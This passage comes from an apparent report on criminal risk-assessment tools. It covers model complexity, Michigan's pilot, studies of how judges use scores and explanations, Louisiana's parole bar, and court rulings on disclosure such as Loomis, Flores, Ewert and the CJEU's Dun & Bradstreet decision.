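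It worked so well partly because of the make-up of the training data. The releases from 2015 to 2018 included only reoffenders, so a policy that leans towards lower scores may partly correct for the missing non-reoffenders. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this, but reply that any agency training on recent releases would face the same shortage.

The policy had better balanced accuracy than averaging the models, picking one at random for each person, or taking the highest score. Singh and Castillo did not compare it with the simplest alternative, a single scoring model with a higher cut-off. This alternative would also reduce false positives and increase misses, and it would be much easier to explain in court. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from having 78 models.

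Under this policy, unlike with a higher cut-off, an agency could truthfully tell a court that 78 near-equal models all marked this person as high risk, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice among them. In a disputed case, the prisoner gets the benefit of the most lenient model without having to find it. Different people's scores will come from different models, which some may consider unfair, but each score is still one sum that a person can check. A tool with three risk bands would need a further step, because 12 points in one model may not mean the same as 12 in another.

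### When complexity might be worth it

The best evidence for complex models comes from large datasets. In Kentucky, boosted trees had the highest AUC among the complex models on all 12 prediction tasks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the size of the dataset may explain why complex methods did slightly better there than linear ones. A small advantage can affect many people, especially when the offence is rare. Only 0.7 per cent of the Kentucky defendants, or 700 in every 100,000, had a new violent charge within six months that led to a conviction. If a readable tool identified 60 per cent of those 700 and had a false positive rate of 20 per cent, it would flag 420 people correctly and 19,860 wrongly. A complex model that lowered the false positive rate to 19 per cent would wrongly flag 993 fewer people.

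That would be a real benefit, and one an agency could reasonably care about. But about 98 per cent of the people the complex model marked would still be false positives, and they would find it harder to learn why they were marked. Rare offences also provide few examples to learn from, which makes it easier for a flexible model to fit coincidences rather than real patterns. The Kentucky records contain roughly 1,750 of these violent cases, and the Broward data, which count any new violent charge, contain about 164.

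The fact that one kind of error does more harm than the other is a weaker argument for a complex model. Durham made HART err on the side of caution, and a developer can do the same with a points scale. Zeng and colleagues tuned theirs to a wide range of balances between overestimating and underestimating risk.

An agency that wants a black box should fit a readable model to the same records, test both on people released later, and publish the error rates at the cut-off it intends to use. If the black box spares 993 people from detention, a court can weigh that benefit against the weaker explanation, but a difference no larger than chance would produce is not evidence of a benefit.

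### What Michigan has disclosed

Michigan is a current example of how little an agency may publish before it starts using a new tool. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the state corrections department's announcement of a tool for predicting violence in prison. The department developed it with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, and planned to begin a pilot in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Michigan holds about 32,000 prisoners at four security levels, which determine how freely they can move and affect their access to vocational training and higher education. The new system will use continuously updated data, whereas the present one uses facts that staff collect at set intervals.

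The department expects predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate. It has not explained how it calculated that figure (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). If the present system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30 per cent increase would bring it to 0.78, a large improvement. If the increase applies only to the part of the AUC above 0.50, the level expected from guessing, the AUC would rise to 0.63. The department could also mean 30 per cent fewer errors of one kind, without reporting any change in the other kind.

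Cartwright notes that the announcement also leaves out the model's inputs, whether staff can override a classification, and the safeguards against bias. The announcement does not call the tool AI, although Recidiviz says it uses AI for other tasks, such as reducing paperwork. A prisoner moved to a higher level during the pilot could not tell from the announcement whether the Michigan model was a points scale that fits on one page or a random forest of several hundred decision trees.

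The department says the pilot will test how well the tool performs before any wider use. During the pilot, it could also run a points scale on the same prisoners and data at very little extra cost. Without that comparison, even if a 30 per cent improvement were proven, the department could not tell whether it came from the model's complexity or from fresher data.

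## Observing what judges and officers do with an explained score

When critics objected to HART, Durham Constabulary replied that custody sergeants made the final decision. Agencies often defend partly explained scores this way because they expect someone who knows the case to notice when the score is wrong and set it aside. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to Rudin, Wang and Coker, agrees that scores inform decisions without making them. But it argues that even a simple public formula cannot ensure that a tool does what people want, because so much depends on how they use it.

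If the defence is sound, people should reject wrong scores more often than right ones, and an explanation should help them do so. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this. Suppose that a tool is right about 70 of 100 people and wrong about 30, and that officials follow it more often once it comes with an explanation (the numbers are invented):

| | Right scores followed | Wrong scores rejected | Correct decisions |
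|---|---|---|---|
| **Score alone** | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 60 |
| **Score with explanation** | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 68 |

The officials make more correct decisions with the explanation, but only because they follow the tool more often and it is usually right. They catch six fewer of its mistakes, and catching mistakes was the reason for having a human decide.

### Predictions with and without a score

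Dressel and Farid, whose two-input model matched COMPAS, also asked 462 online workers to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. The workers did about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The original workers were told after every prediction whether it was right. Judges don't get this feedback, and people who didn't get it did worse than the algorithm.

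Seeing a score seems to make people's risk estimates somewhat more accurate. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked about 600 online workers to estimate the risk posed by pretrial defendants, and showed a score to only some of the workers. Those who saw it were still less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate it was. They were also more likely to raise their estimates in response to the score when the defendant was Black.

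Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) also tested specialists in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. Their 609 participants included 68 data scientists, criminology students and professionals, some of whom use RisCanvi at work. Everyone read 23 facts about each of 11 released prisoners (composites of real cases) and estimated the chance that the person would return to prison for a violent offence within two years. Most participants then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

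The specialists' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Three of the 11 prisoners reoffended, so there are only 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender to rank. The rise equals about two more pairs ranked correctly. The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.75 on these cases.

Comparing people's estimates before and after they see a score can also exaggerate its benefit. In one round, online workers who were shown the algorithm's estimate as a probability improved from an AUC of 0.58 before seeing it to 0.67 after. A control group that never saw an estimate had an AUC of 0.65, so the score's benefit was 0.02 when measured against the control group, compared with 0.09 when measured before and after. Portela and colleagues suggest that people may have tried less hard at first because they expected help. The control group had only 17 members, so chance could also explain the difference between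 the groups.

Officials could instead commit to a judgement before seeing the score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes and reanalyses a 2021 experiment in which Riccardo Fogliato and two co-authors tested this with 531 online workers. Each worker judged 40 people from Pennsylvania sentencing records. Some saw the score at once, and others only after making their own prediction. Fogliato's team found no sign that seeing the score first drew people's predictions towards it. Recording a first judgement would still be useful, because it would show whether the score changed the official's mind.

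### Adding an explanation

Portela and colleagues varied how they displayed the risk but did not test explanations. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin tested them in 2021, comparing four kinds on two tasks, one of which was predicting reoffending. On that task, lists of contributions helped most. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model more when it was right than when it was wrong.

A separate online experiment with 559 participants compared counterfactuals with SHAP contributions on real pretrial data. The two helped people with different tasks, such as judging the model's accuracy or its fairness. Neither improved all three of the accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's own predictions.

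These experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation because everything else on the screen stays the same. But the participants are online workers, not judges, so they do not hear from a defence lawyer and their mistakes do not send anyone to jail.

The best evidence on judges comes from a small study, *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, in which Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting American state judges who used the PSA in their own courts and had served for 16 years on average. The judges thought aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants with realistic records. The researchers then showed them counterfactuals, such as that one fewer missed court date would have led to a less restrictive recommendation, and let them change their decisions.

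All eight at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One thought that a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Others were confused because some of the listed changes would make the recommendation stricter and others would make it more lenient, and they asked which ones applied. A report on Daniel might include the fact that an earlier violent conviction would have raised his scores. A judge who misread this could detain Daniel because of a conviction he doesn't have.

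Once the judges understood the counterfactuals, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges extra training, and nearly all of those four could then explain a counterfactual correctly, but they also ignored the counterfactuals. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Lawyers routinely ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not how a tool would have scored someone with a different past.

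One judge could imagine using a counterfactual at a hearing. If a recommendation depended on an old missed court date, and the defendant had since been through treatment, the judge might discount the missed date and want to know what difference it made to the recommendation. This suggests that counterfactuals should go to the defence first, so that a lawyer can bring the judge the kind of information these judges wanted, which is evidence about the entry the recommendation depends on.

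Eight judges are too few to estimate how common such misreadings are, and nobody's liberty was at stake. But all eight made the same mistake, so an agency should test its own wording on judges before printing counterfactuals in court reports.

### Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The economist Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the next few years the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial offending also increased. Her study covers real decisions across a whole state, but other changes in Kentucky at the same time could have affected the results.

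A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, dealt with that problem by randomising. Staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the court saw the PSA report only if the last digit was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The court commissioners who used the reports did not have to follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed early data from the trial and found that the reports had little overall effect on decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the reports did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail.

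The trial cannot show what the explanation contributed, because every report gave the scores and a recommendation together with the scores' inputs, the defendant's age and criminal history. Commissioners without the report still had a police affidavit, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. The result may also depend on which officials took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less readily to recommendations, and examines how the estimated effect changes.

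Judges in a similar trial in four Utah counties did respond. *Triage Score* gives results for 9,855 first arrests, with defendants assigned at random to have their PSA report shown to the judge or withheld. The paper reports each combination of decision and recommendation as a share of all cases. Dividing by the number of recommendations of each kind gives these rates, in which "release" means release without cash bail:

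| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge did not order it | 80% | 72% |
| Tool did not recommend release, judge ordered it | 15% | 16% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 42% | 48% |

Seeing the report made judges more lenient, raising the share of all defendants released without cash bail from 18 to 24 per cent. They still rejected nearly three-quarters of the tool's recommendations to release. They decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer, so nobody could tell them if an entry was wrong. Their check on the tool consisted of reading the charges, an officer's account of the arrest and any record they chose to look up.

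### Deference and selective override

An official who defers to a score follows it even when there is good reason not to. A high rate of agreement does not prove deference. Utah judges agreed with the tool in 42 per cent of cases when they had not seen its recommendation, so most of the 48 per cent agreement among those who had seen it would probably have occurred anyway. The agreement between Durham's officers and HART does not prove deference either, because they too might have reached the same decisions without the score. A decision that follows a score later found to be wrong is a clearer sign of deference, especially if the file already contained the correct information.

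Judges can also defer to a score as a matter of policy. One judge whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed had instructions to follow the PSA's recommendations so that researchers could find out how well they worked. Another followed them for consistency when they differed only slightly from the judge's own view. A third accepted scores at either end of the scale and looked closely at the individual facts only when the score fell in the middle. That saves time, but a false entry that pushes someone to the top of the scale may then get the least scrutiny.

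The opposite problem is selective override, in which officials follow the tool when it suits them and overrule it in a pattern that harms some defendants. To detect this, an agency has to count overrides in each direction separately, as in the Utah table, and then break the counts down by offence and race. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and a judge rejects the recommendation for 40 of the Black defendants and 25 of the white defendants. Neither an audit of the scores nor a perfect explanation of each one would reveal the difference. Yacoby and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools increased racial disparities because judges responded more punitively to Black defendants' scores.

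Overruling a score can be reasonable, and several of the eight judges gave plausible reasons for doing so. One thought the PSA useless in domestic violence cases. But a reason can't be checked unless it is recorded. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommended clearer procedures for overrides and monitoring of how they affect decisions.

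Prison staff can overrule a tool less visibly by altering its inputs. Professionals told Portela and colleagues that they sometimes offset a high rating on one RisCanvi item with a low rating on another, so that the final score matched their own view of the prisoner. They may have good reasons, since the items allow only "yes", "maybe" and "no". But a list of how much each item contributed to the score would then mislead readers about the prisoner, even if it described the model's calculation accurately. If low family support appeared as a leading factor, the prisoner could not tell whether an assessor had observed it or had used it to raise the total. An agency can look for such adjustments by having a second assessor rate the same prisoner without seeing the first result, and by checking whether scores cluster just below or just above a cut-off.

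### What people hear in "high risk"

A "high risk" label often means a modest probability. Even at the top new-arrest score in Bernalillo County, only 30 in every 100 defendants had a new arrest, and OxRec's high band for violence starts at a probability of 30 per cent.

People take such phrases to mean something stronger, as the mock jurors mentioned earlier did. Moore and colleagues warn that the phrases let preconceptions and stereotypes take over. Specialists also disagree about which risks count as "high". In focus groups run by Portela and colleagues, people with expertise in prisons and criminology regarded a risk above 30 per cent as high, while some data scientists would not have called 50 per cent high.

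The evidence that printing the number helps is mixed. In the Catalan experiment, workers who saw only a category finished with an AUC of 0.62, and those who also saw a number finished with 0.61. However, AUC measures only how well people are ranked by risk, so it would stay the same if someone doubled every probability, even though that person might detain far more people. Wording matters too. Portela and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a risk of violence to be higher when they read it as a frequency, such as 30 in 100, than as a percentage. A court report could therefore give the percentage with both counts, such as the 30 people who had a new arrest and the 70 who did not.

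An agency can test whether a judge has misread a band by asking how many out of 100 people in that band the judge expects to be arrested again. It should also ask the judge what the score predicts. One of the eight judges could not see why a young defendant facing a single charge had a new-arrest score of 2, apparently because the judge thought the score described the current charge instead of a future arrest.

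Even a judge who understands the probability may expect too much of it. *Triage Score* points out that a risk score estimates what will happen if a person goes free, but the judge also needs to know how bail or detention would change that outcome. Some people would be arrested again whatever the judge decided, and some would not. A third group would be arrested only if released, and a fourth only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Bail prevents an arrest only in the third group. Two defendants with the same 30 per cent risk may have very different chances of belonging to that group, and a list of what contributed to their scores cannot show the difference.

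### Confidence from a plausible reason

An explanation can make a score more persuasive without making it more accurate. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which people trusted a tool more even though the explanation misdescribed how it worked. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, an essay based on a case study of COMPAS, argues that explanations can turn uncertainty into justification.

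This might happen with Daniel. A busy judge who sees only "Score 4" may ask where the 4 came from, but one who sees "Score 4, mainly because of a pending charge and his age" may accept that as an answer and not ask whether the charge is weak or whether age predicts anything in that county. One of the eight judges became more confident after seeing the counterfactuals, although they contained no new information about the defendant. The judge would make the same decision and "just even be more firmly convinced I was right".

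It is a warning sign if judges who see an explanation become more confident, or agree with the tool more often, but get no better at rejecting wrong scores. An agency could test for this before adopting a report format by giving judges past cases with known outcomes, some with a deliberately wrong input, and showing the explanation to half of the judges. If those judges accept the faulty scores at least as often as the others, the explanation is not helping them catch errors. None of the field studies described here included this test.

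### Louisiana's parole score

In Louisiana, a risk score can end a prisoner's chance of parole before anyone can overrule it. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners whom a tool named TIGER rates as low risk can have a parole hearing. ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible. Seven national experts said that no other state used scores to rule out parole automatically for so many prisoners.

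The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER to decide which prisoners needed services such as counselling or job training. The calculation may well be simple, since LSU said in 2021 that new versions then in development used logistic regression. Most of the inputs concern a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and none reflects efforts at rehabilitation in prison. A full explanation could help a prisoner find a false entry, but it could not help someone who accepts the entries as true and has changed since, because the parole board is not allowed to hear that argument.

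The law's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, said it would make the system more efficient by removing unrealistic applications, which he blamed for delaying more deserving prisoners. Yet the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. Between August and mid-December 2024, at least 70 hearings were cancelled because of the prisoner's score.

A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News found that the board paroled 185 people in 2024 and 2025, compared with 858 in the previous two years. The score is only one possible cause of the drop. The same law requires a unanimous vote and three years without a disciplinary offence, and the governor has appointed five of the board's seven members. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) adds that a growing share of prisoners have convictions for violence. It also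 describes a new review of people whose scores bar them from parole but who must by law be released early for good conduct. The board can use their risk information to set conditions for their supervision, but not to release them sooner.

Two men's cases show what the parole hearing used to add to the score. Alonzo Allen, serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, had a moderate score when he came before the parole board in 2021. The prison warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, had the same score and a similar record. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and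 enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible for parole.

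## Meeting the legal requirements for disclosure

Calvin Alexander lost his parole hearing because of his risk score. Most people with a risk score can contest it before a judge or a board, but how well they can do so depends on what the agency or vendor must disclose. The law on this varies widely. In Wisconsin, a defendant at sentencing can see his answers but not how they are weighted, whereas in Idaho nobody can use trade secrecy to withhold the calculation of a pretrial score from the person being scored.

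### Loomis and the right to accurate information

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores for pretrial risk, reoffending and violence, all of them high. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. The two sentences came to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

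In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis claimed that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued mainly that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that secrecy prevented him from checking the score. He compared his case with *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen.

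The court found the comparison imperfect. Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 earlier arrests. He could check those answers against his own knowledge and the public record. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

This answers an objection about inputs, but Loomis also objected to the weights. He could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he could not find out whether the twelfth counted as much as the first, or whether the software added them up correctly. A Dutch defendant could have confirmed all 13 OxRec answers and still received a score from the wrong formula. The list of 21 answers may not have covered all the inputs, because the vendor's guide said the scores also made limited use of facts such as criminal associates and substance abuse. The court wrote that Loomis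 could verify the score "to the extent" that it rested on his answers and public data, but nobody in the courtroom could say how much of it did.

The suggestion that Loomis could argue from other facts is not much better. A steady job might persuade a judge to be lenient, but it doesn't show that the software gave the wrong result for someone with his record.

Evidence of accuracy might have made up for some of this, but the court's evidence was mixed. A New York study had found the reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's corrections department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study, however, scored the general scale at 0.70, which met the conventional standard, and the violence scale below it. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population.

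### Group data and gender

Loomis also argued that using a score based on group data violated his right to an individual sentence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. It saw no violation when the score was one factor among several, because judges could disregard a score that did not fit the defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10 per cent of cases.

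Secrecy directly affected his third claim, which concerned gender. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court never established who was right, and held that either use of gender was acceptable because it made the tool more accurate.

Using gender could have opposite effects on a man's score under the two accounts. Suppose his raw score is higher than those of 68 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women. Compared only with men, he is in the seventh decile, which COMPAS labels medium risk. Compared with a group that is half men and half women, he scores higher than 79 per cent of people, which puts him in the eighth decile, labelled high risk. Using gender may therefore have lowered Loomis's score if the state's account was correct, and probably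 raised it if his own was. The court also noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim, which would have tested the use of gender more directly, and had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

### The warnings and limits in Wisconsin

The court let judges go on using COMPAS but required a written notice in every presentence report that contains it. The notice must list the limits on use and give five cautions:

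- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of the weights and the method of scoring.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The comparison group is national, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- The developers intended the tool for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

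The court expected the cautions in the notice to change as evidence arrived, so the fourth could be replaced after a Wisconsin validation study. The notice is useful to a judge who would otherwise take the scores at face value, but it gives no guidance on how far to discount them. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) criticises the court in its subtitle for failing to protect due process rights.

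Under the limits, a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Yet the court allowed judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison, which is hard to reconcile with the first limit. If two people face prison and a low score diverts one of them, the score has helped decide who is incarcerated.

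The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had essentially given COMPAS "little or no weight". At the original hearing, the judge had named risk assessment tools among the reasons for calling Loomis an extremely high risk. At a later hearing, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but any judge can say so afterwards, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove it.

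In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), two justices agreed with the result but added their own opinions. In Chief Justice Patience Roggensack's view, a judge may lawfully consider a risk score, weighing it with other evidence, but may not rely on it for the sentence. The distinction is sensible, but an appeal court can apply it only if the sentencing judge has recorded how the score affected the decision.

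Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to set out the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of COMPAS on the record. She also admitted that the court did not understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused a request from its vendor, Northpointe, to file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get", she wrote. Northpointe's brief would have been partisan, but the justices could have allowed for that.

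*Loomis* is a weak precedent for the claim that a list of answers explains a score. The ruling permits a court to consider an unexplained score within limits, and it rests partly on the finding that the score in this case had little effect on the sentence.

### What Flores v. Stanford made the vendor produce

A group of New York prisoners had much more success with the same vendor. They were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes committed before they were 18, and they sued the parole board in March 2018. They claimed, among other things, that COMPAS sometimes treated youth as an aggravating factor, although the Constitution entitles such prisoners to a realistic chance of release based on maturity. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at 13. He was now 26, had a high score for violence, and had been refused parole three times.

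On 12 February 2021, in *Flores v. Stanford*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe, which was not a party to the case, to produce its norm group data and the regression models for two scales, general and violent reoffending. The norm group data is information on offenders from several jurisdictions, which Northpointe used to build its models and convert raw scores into the results that the board sees. The court did not order Northpointe to publish the source code or to give the prisoners anything. Only eight named lawyers could see the material, unless Northpointe agreed to let an expert see it or the court overruled its objection.

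Northpointe objected to the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who had tried to reconstruct COMPAS from outside. The company said that giving her access would threaten its "very existence" and accused her of a vendetta. Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy rejected the objection on 28 September 2021. Lawyers could use her three-step reasoning in other cases.

She first asked whether the material was relevant. Northpointe's earlier disclosures confirmed that age was an input but did not explain how it affected the score, which was what the prisoners needed to know. The material was relevant even though only Delima had a high score, because all the prisoners were challenging the board's use of the tool.

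The judge then weighed the risk to the vendor, Northpointe. American law does not absolutely protect trade secrets from disclosure in court. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the confidentiality orders. Her public criticism of COMPAS was not evidence that she would break them. Any leak would cost Northpointe money rather than endanger the public, and the court could order compensation.

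Finally, the judge considered what the prisoners would lose. Their lawyers already had the documents but could not understand them without an expert, so disclosure to the lawyers alone would have been useless. This is the clearest judicial answer to the reasoning in *Loomis*. The prisoners wanted to argue about the weight given to age, so knowing only that age was an input was not enough.

The order allowed Rudin to have the material only on paper. She could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it, share it outside the permitted group, or use it in other work, and she had to destroy her notes when the case ended. An expert can still read a regression formula's weights on paper and calculate a few scores by hand, but can hardly refit the model, test its calibration or compare groups without scanning the dataset or putting it into a computer. The order may therefore have let Rudin read how COMPAS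 treated youth without letting her properly test whether that treatment was justified.

The ruling also strengthens the view that COMPAS is secret rather than too complex to understand, because the court described the models behind both scales as regressions. The court did not decide whether the models were trade secrets. The prisoners' lawyers raised the question only at the hearing, too late for Northpointe to respond.

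According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the court ordered settlement talks in February 2023 and declined for the time being to let the prisoners sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The case was in mediation that May. The Clearinghouse still lists it as ongoing, with no winner and no relief granted, though its summary dates from June 2023. *Flores* is authority for making a vendor disclose a model to an expert, but not for the claim that using COMPAS is unconstitutional.

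Three and a half years passed between the lawsuit and the decision to admit the expert. A person detained before trial cannot wait that long, even if someone serving a life sentence can.

### Ewert and tools nobody has checked

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violence or sexual offending. He objected that researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. He did not need to see a formula to make this objection.

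In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its governing statute, which requires it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate. The majority held that a risk score counts as information. The service had known for many years of the concern that its tools might work differently for Indigenous prisoners, but had neither investigated it nor stopped using the tools. To keep using them, it had to research whether this was true, and it might have to change or abandon them depending on the results.

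Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased, because the service breached its statutory duty by failing to check them. But his constitutional claims failed because the evidence did not establish that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but not a new assessment or his release. Two of the nine judges would have found no breach, because they read the statute as requiring the service to keep accurate records, not to validate psychological tests.

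The Wisconsin court faced the same gap in the evidence but reached a very different result. It knew that nobody had validated COMPAS for the state's population, and it responded by requiring a warning. The rulings do not directly conflict, because the Canadian court had a statute about accuracy to apply. But the Canadian approach has a practical advantage because it requires the agency to produce the evidence, and the agency can afford a validation study far more easily than a prisoner can.

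### American disclosure laws

Some states have settled the question by statute, at least for bail. Idaho's 2019 law opens the documents, data and records used to build or validate a pretrial tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. When a court has considered a score, the defendant can review all the calculations and data behind it, and neither the builder nor the agency can block that review by claiming trade secrecy. Under this law, Daniel would not need a lawsuit or a judge's permission for his expert.

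In the same year, California passed a law requiring pretrial agencies to publish each tool's items, scoring, weights and validation studies. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it does not apply to the state's prisons, which still use COMPAS, whose weights are undisclosed. A defendant in California may therefore be able to recalculate the score used at the bail hearing but not one used years later in prison.

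Newer laws have tended to regulate who makes the decision or how the paperwork is prepared. Since July 2025, Virginia has required a human official to make decisions on pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. The law rules out an automatic bar like Louisiana's, but it doesn't entitle anyone to see the tool's weights. California and Utah passed laws in 2025 that require police to disclose when AI has helped write a report, but these don't make risk scores any easier to check.

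Where no statute applies, courts can still interpret due process more broadly than Wisconsin did. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a man had seen only a summary of the LSI-R assessment that influenced his probation conditions. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that he was entitled to the whole assessment, including the questions and his answers. The LSI-R score is the sum of its items, so the completed form shows much of the calculation.

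A court made a more demanding order in a case about facial recognition. Francisco Arteaga became a robbery suspect in New Jersey after software matched his image to surveillance footage. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that prosecutors had to disclose the software's identity, design, specifications and operation, and the database it had searched. Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for this information. The case does not settle what a defendant can learn about a risk score, because a face match is evidence about a past crime rather than a forecast. But the argument for disclosure also applies to risk scores, since in both cases the state uses software to justify holding someone and the defence needs to know how the software could be wrong.

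Brandon Garrett, the legal scholar who criticised the notice in *Loomis*, argues that due process requires notice and a chance to respond, and that a black box gives no notice. He wants governments to use readable models instead. His argument is strong where a readable model predicts as well as a black box, which is often true of risk scores. American courts have not adopted his position, and a defendant who relies on it before a judge who follows *Loomis* will probably lose.

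### A mobile phone contract and the right to an explanation

The leading European ruling on disclosure arose from a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. A phone company in Austria refused the contract to a woman, known in the case as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

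Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation. The company must give a concise, easily understood description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, even when the process is complex.

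The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is intelligible enough. But it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use that term.

The words "actually applied" matter most for a risk score. An explanation based on OxRec's published formula would have failed this test because the probation service's program calculated something else. A list of contributions from a surrogate model should also fail if the surrogate produces its results differently from the tool.

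The ruling is less helpful to someone who wants to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had treated her consistently. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. A defendant could therefore receive an accurate statement such as "with one fewer arrest you would be medium risk" and still be unable to dispute the weight given to an arrest.

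EU law handles trade secret claims more fairly than Wisconsin does. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judges held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A vendor may still be allowed to withhold information, but it must do more than assert that its formula is secret.

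### Whether the ruling reaches police and criminal courts

Directive 2016/680, not the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors, criminal courts or prisons process personal data to investigate crimes or carry out sentences. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does not interpret that directive.

The directive is weaker on this point. It gives people access to their data, but its access article omits the phrase about the logic involved, on which the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation. "An explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which helps judges interpret the directive but does not create a right by itself. National law can also restrict access to protect an investigation and leave access to material in a criminal case file to the ordinary rules of criminal procedure.

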